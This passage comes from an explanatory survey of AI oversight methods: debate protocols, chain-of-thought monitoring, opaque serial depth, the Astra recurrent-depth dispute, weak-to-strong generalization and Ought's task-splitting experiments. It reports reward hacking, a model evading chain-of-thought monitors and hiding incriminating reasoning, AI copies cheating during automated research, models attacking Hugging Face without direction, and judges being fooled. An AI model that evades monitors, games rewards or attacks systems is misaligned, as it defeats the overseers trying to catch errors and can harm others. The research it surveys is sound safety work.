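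Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that part in the same way, he will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding the mistake, and Bob never has to find it.

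However, Bob can attack a true argument the same way, by doubting every part of it a little. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. The smaller ρ is, the fewer debates it takes to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. An honest Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable, but a true argument that isn't stable may also lose. Somebody using the method would therefore reject some correct answers in order to avoid accepting wrong ones.

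The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Bob could still lose on some of them, and his winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. The computing that the proof allows him grows about eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it gives no practical way to build him because the construction requires already knowing the right answers, so training would have to find him. The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

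### Testing whether an argument is too sensitive

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a choice each time Alice splits a claim. He can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, which makes her lose at once, or choose one of the parts to debate further.

Their example is a claim that people should accept if most of the published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that two thirds of them, 66, are sound and support the claim. If the claim is false, no more than 49 papers meet that description, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of picking one that Alice is wrong about.

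If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn her conclusion. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it by picking one of the 50 at random. The rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive, even though it may be true. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when each step relies on human judgement, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that one mistake could reverse.

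*Fractional block sensitivity* measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, and it is equivalent to the stability number ρ. Bob gives each part of the argument a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the parts is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If Bob then picks a part at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

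The advantage grows with the depth of the tree. If the claim about each paper depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a lie. Repeating the debate 293 times would raise the chance to at least 99%, and each debate needs only one human judgement.

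This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that can only ask human judges questions can do substantially better, because the number of questions it needs grows in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the depth of the tree. To get past that limit, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements. Li and colleagues doubt that the classic methods for doing this with computer programs would work for people, since we would more or less have to "read the code" of human judgement.

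Many important arguments are therefore no faster to check by debate. A mathematical proof that needs all 99 of its steps to be right has a ρ of 99, so debating it is no faster than checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in their 2025 paper that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate only the rest. A legal contract can be as fragile as a proof, and the 2023 paper mentions misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions. Lean wouldn't help there, because no program can check what a contract's clauses mean.

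A single AI system may also be able to convince the judge without an opponent, using methods described in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). Li and colleagues explain that these methods work if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong, which is similar to requiring a low ρ, or if the human answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

### What the judge has to get right

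In theory, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For a question n bits long, about log n bits are enough for essentially any problem that debate can settle. Alice again writes down every step of a calculation, and Bob gives the position of a wrong one. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn the position and three more to check the step. Alice must still write down the million steps, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

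Because the judge looks at so little, the judge needs to be right about it. The proofs treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a box that answers any question and whose answers are correct by definition. If people would consistently answer some question wrongly, their answer still counts as true in the theorems.

| Result | Assumption about the judge | Assumption about the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem (2018) | A quick program that is never wrong | Unlimited computing power |
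| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Answers may vary at random | They can predict human judgements, and Alice can write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Fixed answers that define the truth | An honest Alice can answer every part of a stable argument |
| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | Fixed answers that define the truth | An honest Alice can answer every part of an argument with low ρ |
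| Number of bits to inspect (2026) | A program that reads and checks without error | Unlimited computing power |

Even occasional mistakes by judges would cause trouble. Suppose judges wrongly reject one honest claim in a hundred, at random. If Alice is honest and has to win all 293 debates in the example above, she will lose at least one of them about 95% of the time. Judges could instead count how many debates she loses, but a liar might lose only one in 64, which is not much more than the one in a hundred an honest debater would lose. Asking several people about each claim would help, as long as their mistakes are independent.

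Systematic mistakes are harder to correct, because asking more people who make the same mistake doesn't remove it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this as an open question in 2023. Irving and colleagues had already worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion. They thought there must be some standard of judgement above which debate works, but they didn't know whether people meet it. They suggested training judges, giving better judges more weight, and taking majority votes.

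Voudouris, Witte and Akata examined the problem in a 2026 paper on what they call *judge hacking*. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win. They argued that judges need to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, not just on average. A judge who is right about 99% of claims offers little protection if a debater can make the debate end on one of the other 1%. AI judges do get fooled in training, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that adding an opponent makes this less common.

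Voudouris and colleagues proposed juries as a possible defence, provided the jurors differ. If three jurors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three share a false belief, the majority will be wrong too.

Carro and colleagues tried this with juries of language models, and also ran experiments with human judges. When the jurors were copies of one model and the researchers had given most of them the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error. Increasing the number of jurors from three to seven didn't reliably help. Discussion among the jurors improved accuracy only in mixed juries and made uniform ones worse. The mixed juries combined different models with different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which of these mattered. The debaters also had to defend statements the researchers assigned, so they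 couldn't seek out the claims that a jury was most likely to get wrong.

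## The view that a model's own written reasoning should be kept readable

Most leading models already write a chain of thought before they answer, so developers could get some legible reasoning without a new training method. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for keeping this text readable because it gives people a chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. They also argued that developers could lose this chance without meaning to. The 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute, and smaller organisations and universities.

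The reader is usually another program, called a *chain-of-thought monitor*, which flags anything suspicious in the model's written reasoning. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it. Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that such a monitor can detect misbehaviour.

Monitoring a model's reasoning takes less skill than checking its answer. Someone who can't follow a model's code can still understand "Let's hack", a phrase Korbak and colleagues quote from earlier experiments. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking. But a monitor that looks for bad intentions won't help much with honest mistakes it can't recognise.

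A model's chain of thought can be revealing because outcome-based training doesn't score it. Such training discourages a model from announcing a harmful plan in its final answer, since that answer would get a low score. It has no similar direct effect on the chain of thought, which may therefore contain plans that the answer leaves out. People who want readable reasoning but also favor process-based training face a conflict, because process-based training encourages steps that look good.

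Investigators have already relied on models' written reasoning. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, led an investigation of the attack. According to Gizmodo, he said that a lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined" the investigation.

### Why models write their reasoning down

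Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning. Models need to write down intermediate steps on hard tasks, and they often do so on easier tasks even when they don't need to.

The need comes from the design of the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which transforms numbers from the layer below and passes the results up. The top layer produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the model then starts again at the bottom to produce another. It can use what its lower layers computed about earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as written text.

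Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 200 steps that each depend on the one before. The model will run out of layers after 60 steps, so it has to write down its intermediate result, read that back in, and continue, at least three times. Real layers don't divide up the work so neatly, but they have the same kind of limit. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory.

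A model could in principle use words to mean something different from what people mean by them. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learned to write by predicting human text. This argument depends on habits learned in training, whereas the need to write things down follows from how a transformer works.

Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to, but this habit is less dependable than need, because a model might drop it on learning that somebody reads the text. Korbak and colleagues say they don't know how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on habit. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Sabotage that avoids detection probably does, but as people trust AI systems with more important tasks, a model may be able to do great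 damage with one simple action.

### Measuring how much a model can do between words

The argument from need depends on how long a calculation a model can do before it has to write something. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out without producing anything a person can read.

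Depth counts only the operations that must run one after another. A thousand clerks can count a thousand ballot boxes at the same time, but they can't speed up a calculation in which every step depends on the previous result. Transformers do an enormous number of operations in parallel and comparatively few in sequence.

To count the operations, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network down into a *circuit* of simple ones, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

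- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function to the result. All four units work at once, so this takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results it receives (1 step), adds them up in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four results and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

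The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Engineers can often write the same calculation in a shallower way, so the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit C that computes the function f:

depth(f) = min over C of (the longest path through C)

The definition rules out extremely large circuits, because otherwise a giant table of every possible answer would make any calculation look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper limits.

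For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the limit is 11,322 + 20 × log₂T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. For the longest text the model can handle, the limit is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. The count starts again with every token the model writes.

Other designs would allow far more hidden reasoning. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers the model holds for each token, and K is the number of steps in a hidden chain of thought.

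| Design | Where reasoning can continue unread | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers, for one token | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text | (L + T) × log D |
| Hidden chain of thought | From the top layer back to the bottom, K times | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory that people can't read | From one task to the next | No limit in these terms |

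If Gemma 3 27B fed its results back to the bottom layer 1,000 times without writing a token, its limit would rise from about 11,700 steps to about 11.7 million. The argument that long plans have to appear in the text would then be very weak.

The measure requires someone to decide what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no clean definition. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and if developers haven't added new symbols or continuous values to it or changed the model to treat it as some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training. By this count, opaque serial depth has grown slowly in open models over recent years, mostly in line with the number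 of layers.

But the rule doesn't account for how ordinary training later changes the text. A model whose chain of thought had turned into gibberish would get the same score as one that wrote clear English. Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model could do, so somebody still has to read the text to check whether it makes sense.

### What could make the text less useful

Korbak and colleagues warned that several ordinary engineering decisions could make chains of thought harder to monitor. One is to do more outcome-based training. In earlier experiments, language models trained this way drifted away from normal English.

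Rewarding the chain of thought directly could be worse. Developers may want it to be shorter, follow a certain style or avoid offensive language, but training a model for this may make the text reflect its decisions less faithfully. A penalty for length, for example, might teach the model to leave out important steps.

The pressure can also be indirect. Training a model to give agreeable answers may change its chain of thought, since the same network produces both. Developers who use monitors to find and fix faults in training may, over several generations of models, end up with chains of thought that reveal less. Korbak and colleagues didn't recommend showing chains of thought to the public, even though users might report problems, because companies would then want the text to look safe and respectable.

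Finally, developers could adopt a design that does more of its reasoning internally. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release, but didn't ask them to rule out such designs. For example, a developer considering a new design without a monitorable chain of thought might document the decision, or one might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. They also accepted that a small loss of monitorability might be worthwhile if process-based training made a model much safer.

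OpenAI responded to the request for measurements with *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which examined how monitorability changes with more training and longer reasoning. The company's next major model was the first big test of how developers would weigh the results.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used a technique called *recurrent depth*. Such a model, also called a *looped transformer*, runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that looping improves a model's performance without making it larger. It also increases opaque serial depth, because the output of one loop goes into the next without becoming text. The Information reported that OpenAI had limited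 the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

Greenblatt wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about what would follow. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could now "massively increase the recurrence" (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pointed out other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

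Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He called the reporting confused but didn't deny that Astra used recurrent depth. He said the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He agreed that monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture. Pachocki, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo had all co-authored the 2025 paper.

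If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is still much closer to an ordinary transformer than to a model with a hidden chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought, although some news reports gave the impression that a looped model writes nothing until its final answer. Reusing layers adds unread computation before each token, as does making a model bigger.

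Adding layers makes a model slower and more expensive to train, and developers can't easily add more afterwards. But they might be able to train a looped model with few loops and increase the number later. Greenblatt therefore asked whether Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects the academic evidence. Huginn, a small experimental model, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. But another design became unstable at between three and six loops, and the largest looped model in the academic literature uses only two. The essay's guess is that Astra uses three or four.

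It also isn't clear how low the depth must be for monitoring to work. The researcher Fabien Roger had suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 operations in sequence without writing. By his count, GPT-3 does about 400 for each token, so a model could loop through that whole network 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and also co-wrote the 2025 paper, thought this far too generous. Experts in circuit complexity had told him that limiting a circuit's depth guarantees very little unless the limit is very low. He wrote that a limit in the hundreds would be "a fake bound". If he is right, a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's is reassuring only because people have some experience of monitoring models of roughly that depth.

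OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the model card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit the argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

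The company also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The drop may reflect better behaviour, but if the flags depended partly on Astra's chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to the text revealing less.

None of this shows that looping caused the decline. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, but the safety tests compared Astra's monitorability with Sol's, and OpenAI made many other changes to training between Sol and Astra. Outsiders would need to know at least the depths of Sol and Astra to begin to separate the effect of looping from the effects of those other changes.

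Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies for that kind of information a week later. It proposed that they regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their most capable models, including those used only internally, and let outside experts verify the figures. The experts could do this without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving those employees a way to report false statements. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. Kokotajlo wanted Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

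In his essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He had earlier promised more details of Astra's architecture and said that OpenAI could strengthen monitoring. One possibility is to deliberately train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this can work, although nobody yet knows how well the gains last through further training.

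## The view that the best reasoning will not be readable

Suppose an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. Its owners can build the accelerator and see whether it works, or they can refuse. Christiano points out that people who always refuse permanently give up much of what their AI could do. Sceptics about legible reasoning expect people to face this choice often with the most capable systems. Some cite the record of systems trained only on results, and others cite knowledge that nobody can put into words. A third group doubts that a model's written reasoning is reasoning at all.

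### Training on results

The argument from competition owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (Sutton, 2019). Sutton wrote that over 70 years, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into their programs. This helped at first but later held the programs back, while more general methods improved as computing power became cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that developers should build in only ways to discover things.

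The same happened in Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat that version 100 games to 0. Its successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess and shogi, also without human games.

Reasoning models have also relied on results since they appeared in 2024. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that two prominent Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, learned mainly from whether their final answers were correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes where this could lead, setting out five levels of training that range from people judging each answer to a continuous loop in which people provide only the aims, the safety limits and independent oversight. Each step away from human judgement introduces its own source of error.

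If the pattern holds, a developer who insists on reasoning steps that people approve will fall behind one who doesn't. This is a serious problem for iterated amplification, but less so for debate and chain-of-thought monitoring, which don't require developers to train a model on approved steps. Competition will make reasoning unreadable only if unreadable reasoning works better or costs less.

Sutton's examples also come from tasks that are easy to score, such as winning at chess or transcribing speech. Pachocki writes that current training still improves easily measured abilities faster than others. Training on results may therefore have less of an advantage where outcomes are slow or hard to measure, the cases that worried Ought.

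### Knowledge that nobody can state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how.

Christiano argued in 2020 that AI systems would build up knowledge that people have no reliable way to extract, which he called *inaccessible information*. Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say. The model may form a detailed picture of what she is thinking, because that helps it predict her words. The developers can check its predictions against what she says, but not what it tells them about her thoughts. If they reward plausible and consistent answers, they might get a model that reports what it has worked out. They might equally get one that gives the answer it expects them to find most believable, and both could earn the same reward.

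*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The model accurately predicts the planets' movements many days ahead, but its predictions alone don't teach anyone mechanics.

Debate and iterated amplification can use only what somebody puts into an argument. Even Christiano thought it unlikely that either would be enough on its own, because both would eventually miss some knowledge that arguments leave out. People who limited themselves to claims they could check would then be at a disadvantage. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by running experiments on things that are easy to measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and its customers would lose patience, because the experiments didn't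 measure how maintainable the code was or how patient the customers were.

This argument doesn't show how much important knowledge people will be unable to learn from AI. They can learn some of it, since researchers have extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

### Text that looks like thought

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop treating a model's chain of thought as thinking. They argue that a model may only be imitating people when it writes "aha" or "wait a minute", and that outcome-based training does nothing to make such words true.

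They suggest regarding the chain of thought as an addition to the question. If T is the task and A is the added text, then A is useful whenever

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This condition does not require A to make sense to a reader. Certain strings of gibberish, for instance, can make a model ignore its safety rules. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), by the same team, found that models trained on records of solutions to the wrong mazes could solve mazes about as well as models trained on the right ones. It concludes that developers who want accuracy don't need to make the text meaningful.

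If so, keeping the text in good English may only hinder the reasoning. R1-Zero wrote in a mixture of English and Chinese, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on selected English reasoning. The finished model, R1, had further training and scored higher than R1-Zero on competition mathematics. Kambhampati and colleagues would let models reason in vectors, lists of numbers that need not correspond to any word, and they cite early evidence that this improves accuracy. They also worry that fluent reasoning leads people to trust wrong answers.

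However, meaning seems to matter more on long problems. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, trained small models on arithmetic word problems paired with solutions to other problems. The models solved 82% of new problems of the same kind, but only about 20% of the longest, which needed 15 operations. A model trained on the correct solutions solved 98.8% of those. This fits the argument that models need to write down real intermediate results when a calculation is long. But when the model trained on correct solutions was tested on problems harder than any in its training, 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest followed an invalid derivation.

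A chain of thought can contain invalid steps and still reveal a plan to cheat, so monitoring requires less of the text than this criticism implies. Kambhampati and colleagues still think it is unwise to rely on monitoring for safety until someone shows that the text corresponds to what the model is computing.

### What the sceptics would rely on

Kambhampati and colleagues would check the answer and ignore the reasoning. A user, an outside expert or a program could do the checking. In mathematics, the model could write a formal proof for Lean to check. In other fields, people could rely on a system's past results, if results come quickly and mistakes are tolerable.

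Another possibility is to study the model's internal workings. Pachocki still wants readable chains of thought, but he writes that OpenAI can rely on them less and less. One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other programs, which developers have to supervise. Another is that models have become much more capable without writing out any reasoning. He sees promise in training monitors with direct access to the network's internals. But he calls AI "grown more than designed" and compares studying it to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms without fully explaining the whole.

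The remaining hope is that models will generalise well, applying what they learn from questions people can judge to questions people can't. Pachocki considers such generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment and says there is no satisfactory theory of it.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this hope by having a weak model stand in for the human supervisor:

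1. A weak model, the teacher, learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
2. A strong model, the student, learns only from the teacher's labels.
3. A second copy of the strong model learns from correct answers, to show the best that it can do.

They measured the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score).

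If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the second copy 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copies its teacher has a PGR of zero.

The students almost always beat their teachers. Burns and colleagues think this is because a strong model has already learned much of what it needs from its general training, and the teacher only has to draw it out. On 22 sets of language questions, the strongest student with the weakest teacher typically recovered about 25% of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This was the most worrying result, because companies use such predictions to train their assistants.

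A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. With unlimited labels, it should eventually imitate the teacher perfectly, which would reduce the PGR to zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Burns and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse with human teachers, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing can easily imitate human mistakes. The strong models in their tests had also been trained on good human answers to similar questions, and no such answers will exist for questions beyond human ability.

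Success on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones either. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained teachers and students on one collection of human preferences and tested them on others. Their remedy, which keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before this training, did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained with it was 0.33 percentage points better than its teacher on the familiar collection and 2.61 points worse on another. A supervisor who saw only the familiar questions would not know when the remedy had failed.

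AI systems have since taken up this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with two members of their team. The two people spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a test on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, found no clear improvement.

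The copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught this and can still understand the methods the copies invented. Anthropic warns that later methods could become much harder to verify, producing an "alien science". If that happened, people would be supervising AI with techniques they couldn't check.

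### Finding an answer and justifying it

The main reply to the sceptics is that finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished them in 1938 as the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accepted it because it explained their experiments. A model might likewise find an answer by means nobody understands and then give a justification people can check.

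This works perfectly for factorisation. If a model gives 83 × 97 as the factorisation of 8,051, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check it, whether the model found them by searching, by guessing, or by a method it couldn't put into words. If a model supplied the unknown factors of RSA-2048, the number from the discussion of debate, a computer could confirm them almost instantly. People couldn't learn from that check how the model found the factors, which they would also want to know if they used such numbers to protect their secrets.

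A ten-year forecast is harder to justify. Suppose a model says there is a 70% chance that a trade agreement will still be in force in ten years, and experts say 40%. The model may be drawing on thousands of weak patterns in past politics. People can check any facts it cites, but they can't check how much weight each fact deserves, and the model and the experts may disagree only about those weights.

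Waiting ten years wouldn't settle the matter. If the agreement survives, the result favours the model by 0.7 to 0.4, which is less than 2 to 1. Ten independent forecasts with the same probabilities, seven of which came true, would favour it by

(0.7/0.4)⁷ × (0.3/0.6)³ ≈ 6 to 1.

People could test the model on one-year forecasts instead, but they would have to assume that its skill carries over to ten-year forecasts. Some long forecasts, though, have a basis that people can check. For example, everyone who will be 30 in ten years is 20 now, so a forecast of how many 30-year-olds a country will have then depends mostly on figures that anybody can look up.

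### Where the four views part

The four views give different answers to these questions:

- Can people split a hard problem into small steps without losing what it takes to solve it? Iterated amplification depends on this, and sceptics who stress tacit knowledge doubt it.
- Does hearing two AI systems argue help a weaker judge find the truth, even when one of them is trying to mislead?
- If a model's reward depends on convincing somebody, does it learn to be right or to be persuasive?
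- How much accuracy does a model lose by giving reasons that people can check? The argument from competition needs the loss to be large.
- Does a chain of thought reflect what produced the answer closely enough to expose mistakes and bad intentions, and will it continue to do so as models improve?
- When nobody can check an answer, is good performance on questions that people can check a sufficient reason to trust it?

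## Does splitting a problem into small steps lose what is needed to solve it?

People and AI systems have solved some very long problems in small steps, but mostly problems whose steps somebody already knew. Splitting has worked less well when the meaning of one piece depends on the others. The first experiments with splitting used people.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem, the shared notes and the code, and to add something useful before a newcomer took over. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

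The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Many struggled to catch up. One player remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spent the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end, probably because nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it.

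This was a weak test. The players worked for 48 hours in all, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so they spent no more time on many problems than one person might have needed. They were also new to working this way, and nobody gave the same problems to people working alone for comparison. The organisers concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. Relay also differs from the tree of separate questions that Christiano proposed.

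Ought later tested trees in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Its staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about each that was either very likely true or very likely false. The writer then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a few smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second reader added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step, and a single weak step was enough to reject the claim.

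When their estimates were combined, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so they were right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. But Ought chose the rule for combining the estimates after seeing the results, and other rules gave 59% or 55%. Accuracy was 65% with simpler arguments that had quotations but no smaller claims, so the experiment didn't show that more splitting helped.

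Some of the failures came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which seemed to fit. The full review showed that they were older, but the evidence was scattered, and the second reader could quote only 200 characters in reply. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A critic may spend a paragraph describing scenes that make a film sound good without praising it in any single sentence.

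In other cases the judges had enough information to spot the error but missed it. One argument had two true premises, that a reviewer discussed a film's politics and that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading despite a ban in China. Its conclusion, that the reviewer was glad the *political message* was spreading, didn't follow. A more careful judge could have noticed this without seeing the review. More careful judges would not have helped with the activists, because their ages could not be worked out from the quotations.

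### Summaries of summaries

Language models soon made larger experiments possible. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 to summarise novels of more than 100,000 words, though the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at each level, looking only at the text the model had been given. Each training example would have cost over 50 times as much if they had read the whole book.

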